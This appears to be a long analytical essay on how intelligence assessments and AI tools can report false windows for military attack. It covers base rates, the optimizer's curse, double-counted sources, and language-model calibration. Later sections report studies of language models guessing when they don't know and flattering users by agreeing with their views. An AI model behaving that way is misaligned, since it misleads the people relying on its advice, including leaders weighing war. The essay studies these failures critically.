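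The Board reserved its harshest criticism for American intelligence agencies, which said in two 1984 estimates that they "believe strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. It judged this overconfident because the agencies knew very little about how those leaders made decisions. It wanted analysts to set out each major interpretation and weigh both its likelihood and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. Suppose there was a 20% chance that the Soviet fear of war was genuine, and that ignoring a genuine fear would do 100 units of harm while taking propaganda seriously would do 5. The expected harm would be 20 units from ignoring the fear and 4 from taking it seriously, so caution would be the better choice even though propaganda was the more likely explanation.

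### Capability, resolve and aftermath

Errors about capability concern what the adversary's forces can do, while errors about resolve or aftermath concern how long it will fight, who will help it, and what will follow the fighting. The six attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | Capability | Resolve and aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| Germany 1914 | Wrong about how fast Russia would mobilise and France would fall | Wrong about a bearable war |
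| Japan 1941 | Right about the first six months | Wrong that America would settle |
| Israel 1967 | Right | Wrong that victory would bring peace |
| Iraq 1980 | Largely right about Iran's army at the time | Wrong about how Iranians would respond to invasion |
| Russia 2022 | Wrong about both armies | Wrong about Ukrainian resistance |
| United States and Israel 2026 | Right that they could kill Khamenei, wrong that Iran was too weak to close Hormuz | Wrong that Iran would give in quickly |

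All six attackers misjudged the adversary's resolve or the aftermath of the attack. Three also made serious errors about capability, though one of those three was partly right about it. The two kinds of error overlap, since closing a strait takes both means and will, and a different choice of cases might change the counts. The selection also excludes successful raids with few consequences. Still, the pattern fits the kinds of evidence available before a war. Governments can photograph tanks and runways, but a population's willingness to fight an invader may form only after the invasion begins.

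An honest forecast might have made a difference in Baghdad and Moscow, where the assessments seem to have supported what the leader already believed. Better analysis would have helped less in Tokyo in 1941 and Washington in 2026, where leaders had forecasts that were broadly right but found reasons to discount them.

Software built on the same evidence is likely to have the same blind spot. RYAN's known inputs were budgets, labour, resources and reserves, which clerks could count. It had no way to measure whether anyone in Washington wanted a war.

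## How searching data for weakness produces false windows

Software can report a window that isn't there even if its designers, unlike RYAN's, haven't misread the adversary. If it searches noisy data for weakness often enough, it will find some apparent weakness by chance. For example, *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for Brazil's armed forces, describes a software agent that would compare an adversary's capabilities with friendly ones in a given area, highlight the asymmetries, and flag changes such as a shift in an enemy unit's readiness. Staff officers already do this work by hand, but software can repeat it every hour for every unit, and several statistical errors grow with the amount of searching.

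### Rare windows and false alarms

Suppose a true window is open in 1% of weeks. A detector raises an alert in 90% of those weeks, and also in 5% of the weeks when no window is open. Over 10,000 weeks, the detector catches 90 of the 100 true windows and raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 weeks. Only 90 of the 585 alerts, about 15%, are real.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any set of rates. If *p* is the base rate, *h* the share of true windows the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

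P(window | alert) = *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here that is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15.4%.

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this formula to show why accuracy is a poor guide when events are rare. The detector above is right in about 95% of weeks, but a program that never raised an alert would be right in 99%. An alert raises the chance of a window from 1% to 15%, which is a good reason to look more closely. It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the alert is 90% likely to be right because the detector catches 90% of windows. For four in five alerts to be real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.23%, or one false alarm in roughly 440 quiet weeks.

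The 1% is an assumption, because nobody has counted true windows, but researchers have measured base rates for outbreaks of violence. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) forecast outbreaks month by month in more than 190 countries, using past violence and over four million newspaper articles. Just after fighting stops, the risk that it will restart is close to 40%. Once a country has been peaceful for ten years, the risk is about 0.2% a month. If a detector had the same 90% and 5% rates, 92% of its alerts would be correct just after fighting stops, but only 3.5% would be correct after ten years of peace. These outbreaks include terrorism and civil war, so the rates don't carry over to windows between states, but they show how much the value of an alert depends on where the detector is used.

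A good overall score can also hide a weak result. Mueller and Rauh score their model by the chance that it ranks a random month before an outbreak above a random quiet month, so guessing would score 0.5. Across all cases the model scores 0.92. In countries with no fighting for ten years it scores 0.79, and a version that uses only the history of violence scores 0.53, little better than guessing. A buyer who saw only the 0.92 would expect too much of the model in these countries, where a warning is most useful.

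Test data can also mislead a buyer if the rare event is far more common in it than in the field. HCSS's *Catching the Trigger*, a Dutch study of conflict between states, used 9,736 cases, half peace and half conflict. Developers often balance data this way to give an algorithm enough examples of the rare event. But on a half-and-half test set, 95% of the alerts from the detector in the example would be correct, compared with 15% in the field. Unless someone corrects for the real base rate, even an accurate test report will lead commanders to expect too few false alarms.

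*The geometry of conflict* (2026) notes that, without such balancing, a model trained only to minimise its error is unlikely to predict the start of a conflict, because a forecast of something so rare will usually be wrong. It proposes rewarding the model heavily for correctly predicting new outbreaks. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent a war, because a false alarm may only waste some aid or diplomacy. A tool rewarded in the same way for finding enemy weakness would also give more false alarms, and these could lead a leader to start a war.

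Blair, Blattman and Hartman (2014) measured this trade-off in *Predicting Local Violence* by making forecasts for 242 Liberian communities before collecting the data to check them. Their model caught up to 88% of the violence that followed, but it raised so many false alarms that its overall accuracy was only 33 to 50%. Other models miss more, including one prominent approach that detects well under half of conflicts, according to *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025).

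The clearest measurement of how often a system's alerts are right in daily use comes from computer security. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites a large operations centre where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a true attack. That is a single site in a different field, and a military tool's rate could be much better or worse. A buyer should ask for the tool's rate, along with the base rate in the test data.

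### Choosing the best of many plans

A planning tool may compare dozens of ways to attack and rank the most promising one first. Its estimates contain errors, and the top-ranked plan is likely to be one whose error made it look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this problem the optimizer's curse. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option will be too high on average.

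Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen plan's estimated value is at least as high as the truly best plan's, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as the best plan's. The best plan's error averages zero, so the chosen plan's error averages zero or more.

The size of the effect depends on how many plans the tool compares. The leader in the earlier example should strike only if the chance of success is above 80%. Suppose every available plan has the same true chance as in that example, 60%, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Five sets of targets and four starting dates make 20 plans, and five possible mixes of forces raise that to 100.

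| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the best, in standard deviations | Average apparent chance of success of the best | Chance that at least one plan appears to exceed 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 70% | 14% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 78% | 39% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 82% | 62% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90% | 99% |

A staff that studies one plan will wrongly find it good enough about one time in twenty. A tool that searches 100 plans will almost always find one that seems to justify a strike, even if none of them does.

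The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse doesn't mean the optimizer is choosing badly. The top plan may well be the best one available. But the leader's comparison between that plan and waiting is biased toward the strike, because waiting is usually a single option and nobody selected its estimate for being high.

The table shows the worst case, in which all the plans are equally good. When some are clearly better than others, the tool is more likely to pick one of the better plans, and the overestimate shrinks, but slowly. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when the gap is two standard deviations. Their original figure for the first case was 0.22, because of an error in their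 simulation.

Shared errors also weaken the curse. If all 100 plans rely on the same estimate of the rival's air defences, a mistake in it raises or lowers every plan's score together, so choosing the highest-scoring plan adds less overestimation. But one bad assumption can then make the whole list look good.

Dan Altman's *The Strategist's Curse* (2015) applies this logic to the causes of war. Leaders consider many ways of using force and reject most of them, so the one they adopt is disproportionately likely to be one they have overrated. Even unbiased leaders would therefore tend to enter wars too optimistic. Van Evera, quoted by RSIS (2023), a Singaporean school of international studies, found at least some false optimism about relative power before every major war since 1740. Altman's mechanism may help explain this pattern. Wishful thinking is another explanation, and the two are hard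 to separate in the historical record. Altman's mechanism doesn't fit Japan in 1941, where leaders attacked despite forecasts that they would lose a long war.

The usual correction is to shrink each estimate toward the average of comparable options:

adjusted estimate = average + *k* × (estimate − average), where *k* = T² / (T² + N²).

T is the standard deviation of the plans' true chances of success, and N is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example, N is 12 points. If T were 6 points, *k* would be 36/180, or 0.2, and an estimated 82% chance of success would drop to about 64%. If T were also 12 points, *k* would be 0.5 and the estimate would drop to 71%. The leader should wait in either case. If the average, T and N are all correct, choosing by the adjusted estimates removes the curse.

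Ben-Haim asks where those numbers would come from. This is a serious objection for strike plans, because few comparable attacks exist and planners can disagree about which ones count. If planners who already favor a strike set the average at 80%, shrinking will pull every estimate toward 80%. Ben-Haim instead proposes setting a minimum acceptable result and choosing the plan that can tolerate the largest error in its estimate and still meet that minimum. This method needs no average, but it still starts from the original estimates, so a long search can inflate its results too.

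These results are mathematical and apply to people as well as software. It is much harder to establish how much the curse inflates estimates of real war plans, since nobody learns how the rejected plans would have gone. A developer could measure the inflation in simulation by giving a planning tool options whose true value the developer knows, then recording how much the tool overestimates the one it ranks highest.

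### Counting one source several times

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival's air defences have run short of missiles, which is odds of 1 to 9. The analyst then receives a report of a shortage that is four times as likely to appear if the shortage is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the report multiplies the odds by four. Three such reports from independent sources raise the odds to 64 to 9, which is an 88% chance of a shortage.

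If all three reports repeat one informant, the odds are only 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. Once the informant had spoken, the other two reports would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, so they don't change the odds. Many real cases fall in between. If the second and third reports relied partly on the first, and each multiplied the odds by 1.5, the chance would be 50%.

Software that merges databases can easily make this mistake. One informant's claim may enter the system as a raw report, an allied service's summary and a news story based on a leak. These have different authors, dates and wording, so a program that removes duplicate text will keep all three. Detectors can also repeat each other. Suppose two detectors with the rates in the earlier example both issue alerts. The second alert increases the chance of a window from 15% to 77% if their errors are independent, but leaves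 it at 15% if both use the same satellite feed and make the same errors.

The best-known case involved no AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports about mobile biological weapons laboratories from a single informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. The number of reports had no bearing on whether he was telling the truth. Armed forces could find out how often their current systems do something similar by tracing a sample of briefings back to the original observations.

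### What sensors and archives leave out

Sensors can count vehicles and power cuts, but they can't measure a rival's resolve or reveal its hidden reserves and plans. CSET points out that data about human behaviour is especially hard to use because analysts can observe that behaviour only indirectly. A tool that searches what is visible about a rival may record a weakness accurately but misinterpret it.

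Say that most of a brigade's vehicles haven't moved for two weeks. Analysts think there is a 10% chance that the brigade is out of fuel, and if it is, there is an 80% chance of seeing this. A tool that knows only about normal activity might put the chance of seeing it otherwise at 10%. The sighting then multiplies the odds by eight, and the chance of a fuel shortage jumps to 47%. But brigades also stay still to repair vehicles or rest before an offensive. If these unseen reasons raise the chance of seeing parked vehicles without a shortage to 60%, the same image lifts the estimate only to 13%. The sensor has made no error in either calculation. (The adversary may also have parked the vehicles there to be seen.)

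These rates are invented, but favoring what can be counted is a familiar problem in war. Vandepeer (2019), in *Self-Deception and the ‘Conspiracy of Optimism’*, cites the inflated body counts of the Vietnam War, where the United States had no clear measure of success. The Brazilian proposal has a partial safeguard, because its agent would also point out gaps in sensor coverage, which would help a commander treat an area without sightings as unknown rather than empty.

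The record of past wars is just as uneven. Mueller and Rauh count any death in armed conflict as an outbreak, a broad definition that yields 2,112 cases. Almost 90% came within two years of earlier fighting, leaving little more than 200 that began after a longer peace. Past attacks on a temporarily weak rival are far rarer. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, add that data on many possible causes of conflict are poor or missing. They recommend reading conflict forecasts as risk assessments rather than predictions of what will happen.

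With so few past windows to test against, an indicator can seem to predict them by chance. If a developer tests 1,000 useless indicators, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to work, about 50 will. The same could have happened with RYAN, which used thousands of data elements.

Testing a detector also takes a long time. At one true window per 100 weeks, ten windows take about 19 years to appear. If the detector catches nine of the ten, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Showing with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below the 0.23% mentioned earlier would take roughly 25 years of quiet weeks without a false alarm. Even that assumes the weeks are independent, but an army that is short of fuel one week will often be short of it the next.

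Windows that leaders let pass also make a tool's accuracy hard to judge, because they leave no result. Suppose a tool reports 100 windows, leaders attack in five of them, and three attacks succeed. The tool could have been right anywhere from 3% of the time, if attacks in the other 95 would all have failed, to 98%, if they would all have succeeded. The five attacks aren't a reliable guide to the other 95, because leaders presumably chose the cases that looked best.

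An apparent false alarm may have been correct. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) discusses forecasts of violence in north-eastern Nigeria that didn't come true when the armed group Boko Haram retreated in 2015, and argues that the long-term danger there had never gone away. This is a fair defence of a risk estimate, but the maker of a bad tool could also use it to insist that every window nobody acted on was real.

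### When wider data and faster warning expose false windows

More data can also correct these errors. A government with more sources might discover that the idle brigade has full fuel tanks, and one with faster sensors might see that a gap in the air defences has already closed. In the example of the 585 alerts, a second check could look for evidence of strength. If it rejected 80% of the false windows and 10% of the real ones, it would remove 396 of the 495 false alarms and nine of the 90 real windows. The share of remaining alerts that are real would nearly triple, to 45%.

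This works only if the second check has information that the detector lacked. Mueller and Rauh found that in countries that had long been at peace, adding newspaper text to the history of violence raised the score from 0.53 to 0.79. The text included subjects such as trade and diplomacy, which newspapers covered less before an outbreak. But also adding political institutions, child mortality and the prices of 60 commodities did not consistently improve the forecasts. Similarly, Mittermaier and Gottwick found that in West Africa, data on climate and government added nothing to a model that already included past violence.

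News has also helped to predict wars between states. *Saving Human Lives* (2014) reports that the volume of conflict-related news rises well before such wars, and that a model using only information available at the time predicted their onset within the next few months with "up to 85% confidence". That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of the model's warnings would be false in ordinary use. These tests mostly use historical data, and they concern predicting the outbreak of violence, which is a different task from predicting that a rival could be beaten.

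Running the detector more often also produces more false alarms. If it runs every day instead of every week, with the same 5% false-alarm rate per run and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quiet week rises from 5% to 30%. Operators can prevent this by requiring stronger evidence for each alert, but they will then catch fewer true windows or catch them later. Faster warning reduces error if people use the time it saves to check the alert, but increases error if they act sooner instead.

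RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) separates warning, or detecting that something unusual is happening, from interpretation, or working out what it means. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, governments saw the ships and aircraft quickly but could not tell whether Beijing was sending a political signal, coercing Taiwan, deterring others or preparing for war. AI can shorten warning to seconds, but interpretation depends on understanding intentions and context and consulting allies, which is harder to speed up. RSIS accepts that faster warning can strengthen deterrence and readiness, and that delay is sometimes dangerous.

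It proposes four questions to ask before acting on a warning from an AI system: whether others can see the response, whether it can be reversed, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options before anyone understands the situation. Unlike a strike, which raises all of these problems, asking a second team of analysts to look for signs of the adversary's strength raises none, so an alert with a 15% chance of being right is reason enough to ask them.

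## How well language models judge their own certainty

An officer who receives an alert with a 15% chance of being right may ask a language model what the alert means. The model will answer in fluent prose and, if asked how sure it is, will give a percentage. The reliability of that percentage depends on how the software produced it and on what the model's developers rewarded in training.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

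A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the officer asks whether a rival will repair a radar site by March and requires a one-word answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.72, "no" has 0.24 and other words share the rest, software can take 0.72/(0.72 + 0.24), or 75%, as the model's confidence. This works less well for longer answers, because different wordings of the same claim divide the probability between them. It also works less well for models that reason in writing before they answer. The written reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model reaches its final word, so that word can have a probability near 100% even if the reasoning was weak. Some developers also hide token probabilities from their customers.

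The officer can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that for models trained on human feedback, this stated figure was often better calibrated than the token probabilities. But *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that models mostly stated figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, much as people do in conversation. A leader who requires 80% confidence before striking would get a high enough figure from such a model on almost any question.

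Software can also ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. Models choose tokens partly at random, so the answers vary, and if 15 out of 20 are "yes", the confidence in "yes" is 75%. This percentage measures only how consistent the answers are. If the training data contain a common error, the model may give the same wrong answer all 20 times. Asking several different models is of limited help because they can also give similar answers. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents made similar predictions for the tournament's matches, although their calibration differed sharply.

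The methods can give different results. A model might state 90% confidence when only 12 of its 20 answers match, so a briefing that prints "90%" should include how that figure was produced. None of the methods tests whether the evidence is true. If the officer's prompt contains three reports that all repeat a lie from one source, every method can produce high confidence in the lie.

### Expected calibration error

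The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. To report calibration alone, researchers often use expected calibration error (ECE). They sort forecasts into groups by stated probability, measure the gap in each group between that probability and the share that came true, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |statedᵢ − actualᵢ|

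Here *n*ᵢ is the number of forecasts in group *i* and *N* is the total. Take a model that has made 100 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 0 points | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 10 points | 3 |
| 95% | 20 | 15 (75%) | 20 points | 4 |

The contributions add up to 7 percentage points, which researchers usually write as 0.07. This total understates the problem for a leader with an 80% threshold, because the errors are worst in the 95% forecasts, the only ones above that threshold. A quarter of those forecasts are wrong.

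The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so the total doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of 80% forecasts about elections and about armies, and 95% of the election forecasts come true but only 65% of the army forecasts do. Overall, 80% come true, so the gap is zero. Small samples exaggerate the error. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten forecasts at 70% will appear, on average, to be about 11 points off.

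### How models compare with the best human forecasters

The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet. Some come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the others from data series, including ACLED, a database of political violence.

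Superforecasters once led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

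Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The original superforecasters and the latest models had answered no questions in common, so the institute adjusts scores for the difficulty of the questions, and it accepts that this gets less reliable with time. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that forecasters receive the current market price on market questions. By August 2026, none of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard had reliably beaten that price, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their equal scores may therefore partly reflect a price that other people had already worked out.

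Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids the outdated comparison by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same new questions. If a yes/no question resolves "yes", the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), so zero means the two teams did equally well. The table gives average scores from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 70%.

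| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck, although four of the ten beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says he now thinks language models are close to the best humans on political questions. A year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete, and many forecasters have probably changed their minds in the same way. Preseen's system came third in the spring Metaculus Cup. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one of the Cup's questions was whether the United States would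 attack Iran.

The best AI systems now appear to forecast short-term events about as well as the best human teams. But these systems search the news repeatedly, combine several models and adjust the result. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the best bot using a single standard prompt came 18th of 173 in the spring tournament. Combining all 274 bots in the summer gave a score of −12.08, much worse than the top ten. An officer using a general-purpose chatbot is therefore unlikely to get forecasts as accurate as those of the best systems.

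Buyers should also discount tests on past events, because the outcomes can leak into a model's forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) matched superforecasters on ForecastBench rounds whose outcomes were already public, and its developers acknowledged that a few search results revealed the answers. Outcomes can also leak through training data, and telling a model to ignore them doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a test that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to forecast as if they hadn't seen the outcome. A vendor might show that a planning tool "predicts" Russia's failure to take Kyiv in 2022, but the underlying model was trained on accounts of that failure.

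### Whether forecasts are too confident or too cautious

A forecaster can't match professionals on these scores without fairly good calibration, because the scoring rules penalize overconfidence heavily. If the professionals give an event a 30% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose 340 points on that question and would need a one-point advantage on 340 others to make up for it. *AI forecasting in 2026* suggests that this is why successful bot makers often forbid extreme probabilities.

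Direct measurements of calibration are older and less favourable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five leading models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and found all of them overconfident. The best calibrated, Claude Opus 4.5, had an expected calibration error of 0.12, compared with roughly 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters. Its Brier score of 0.227 was closer to the human range of 0.15 to 0.20, so its stated certainty was a bigger weakness than its forecasting ability. Newer models with a full forecasting system around them should do better.

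Models can also be too cautious. *AIA Forecaster* found that language models tend to hedge toward 50%, so its system moves the final probabilities away from the middle. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that models usually change their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrives. This can be dangerous when the original estimate was high. For example, a model that sees an 85% chance that a window of vulnerability is open may lower its estimate only to 75% after reading that the rival's missiles have arrived.

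There is less evidence on geopolitics alone than these results suggest. Metaculus mixes geopolitical questions with ones about petrol prices, elections, sports and company filings, and its 99 shared questions in the spring were too few to measure calibration on each subject separately.

### When models should pass a task to a person

An experiment on civilian tasks shows how much an average can hide. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) inferred models' confidence from their behaviour instead of asking for a number. Eight models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve loans, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or "escalate", which here means passing the case to a person, not military escalation.

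In some runs, the prompt included a hint of known reliability, such as that 91% of applicants with a certain credit score had received a loan. The researchers measured how often each model handed cases over at each level of reliability, then removed the hint. If a model handed over 30% of cases both with an 85% reliable hint and with no hint, they inferred that it acted as if it expected to be right 85% of the time without one.

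By this measure, the models' estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident on most types of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an implied accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for particular types of case ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Larger models weren't consistently better calibrated than smaller ones from the same developer. The exact figures matter less than their spread, because the method is indirect and most of these models were well behind the leading models by late 2026.

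This kind of overconfidence can lead a system to act when it should ask a person. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the system should act only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. A system that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points will act when its real chance of being right is only 65%.

The models' willingness to act was largely separate from their confidence. Mixtral 8x7B was the most overconfident model but still handed over most cases, while GPT-5-mini tended to act even when the hint was barely better than chance. Leaders therefore can't tell from a model's advice to strike or wait how likely it would estimate success to be.

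DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained one model to use the hint's reliability to calculate the expected cost of acting, and it then made almost perfect decisions. When they removed the hint, the model made up a reliability figure, typically between 75% and 85% and generally too high, and calculated correctly from that. A strike estimate could go wrong in the same way, and a reviewer who checked only the calculation would miss the error.

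### Why models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the firm's test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and engineering. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

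GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second for factual accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), yet at maximum effort it guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (late October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. The lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* are 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. If the two Carbon results are comparable, the model guessed more often at high effort than at medium effort.

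A model can have a high guessing rate even if most of its answers are correct. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test, answers 79% of questions correctly, and its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) is 67. So it must get about 12% wrong and decline or partly answer the other 9%, which gives a guessing rate of roughly 57%. Its users will rarely see an error, but when it doesn't know the answer, it gives a false one more often than not. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest guessing rate, at 8%. Declining to answer evidently doesn't require much knowledge, so the large differences between leading models probably come from how their developers trained them.

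*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, explains how training leads models to guess. A model first learns to predict text. It can learn spelling or grammar from millions of examples, but an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, may appear only once. The model then has little basis for telling that fact from a plausible falsehood. The paper shows that if a fifth of such facts appear only once in the training data, a model at this stage should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. The state of one brigade's fuel supply, if it appears in the data at all, is probably a fact of this kind.

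After the text-prediction stage of training, a language model can make errors without being overconfident. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an expected calibration error of 0.007 on a set of exam questions after this stage. After further training to make the model a useful assistant, the error was 0.074, about ten times as large.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models keep guessing largely because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so guessing gives it a higher average score whenever it has any chance of being right. Developers who choose models and training methods by these scores therefore favour models that guess.

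If a wrong answer instead costs *k* points, guessing with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. That is better than zero only when

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*).

The net score from Artificial Analysis subtracts one point for each error, so a model gains on average by giving any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. A test would have to subtract four points for each error to discourage answers below the leader's 80% threshold.

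OpenAI published a comparison in which the grading method determines which model ranks first. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy. If each correct answer earns a point and each error loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

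Forecasting tournaments have always penalised confident errors, which may be one reason the best forecasting systems are better calibrated than models answering factual questions. A military buyer can't assume that the language model inside a planning tool has been penalised for confident errors in the same way.

### How the question changes the answer

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what its user appears to believe or want, also comes partly from training. Developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict these preferences, and then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people favour answers that agree with them, the language model learns to agree. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 such comparisons and found that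 matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

They also found that when users told the model they thought a particular wrong answer was correct, but weren't sure, accuracy fell by up to 27% in the worst-affected model. In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues had users object to answers on mathematics and medicine. Models changed their answers in 58% of cases and ended up with a wrong answer in about 15%.

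Language models show a similar pattern when people ask them what to do, a kind of question that has no answer key. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and rated its answers as better. Leaders may likewise come to prefer an adviser that agrees with them.

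Most of these experiments used models from 2023 to 2025, and developers have worked on the problem since. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people, and said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. None of the experiments concerned a decision to attack, so nobody knows how large the effect would be on such a decision.

A leader who asks "Is now the moment?" will get a different answer from one who asks "What would make this fail?" Some difference is reasonable, because the first question calls for a judgement about timing and the second for a list of obstacles. But the wording also affects what the system searches for. It may retrieve reports of empty depots and broken radars for the first question and reports of reserves and allies for the second, so each answer can be accurate but leave out much of the evidence.

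A model's estimate of the chance of success shouldn't depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a model puts the chance that a strike will succeed at 75%, and in a separate conversation puts the chance that the same strike will fail at 45%. These add up to 120% instead of 100%. If the true chance of success is 60%, a leader who asks only about success gets an estimate that is 15 points too high. In 1980, Saddam Hussein's intelligence officers feared him and told him what he wanted to hear. A model can also give a leader the answer he wants, even though fear plays no part, and he may take that answer as independent support.

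### From many short questions to one decision

Calibration is measured across many forecasts, and the forecast behind a decision to strike may be unlike most of them. Suppose a model has made 1,000 forecasts and is perfectly calibrated on 990. On the other ten, which concern wars, it states 90% confidence but is right half the time. Those ten forecasts add only 0.4 percentage points to its expected calibration error, so its overall record would still look excellent.

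According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers examined human forecasts on about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. They found that events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low.

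Tournament questions also reward forecasters for expecting the status quo to continue, a habit that may mislead in a crisis. In the spring Metaculus tournament, 67% of yes/no questions resolved "no", and the standard prompt included a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sound for most questions, but a strike deliberately ends the status quo, and the leader needs to know what happens next. The Strait of Hormuz had stayed open through decades of tension, so a forecaster who relied on that record could easily have underestimated the chance that Iran would close it in 2026.

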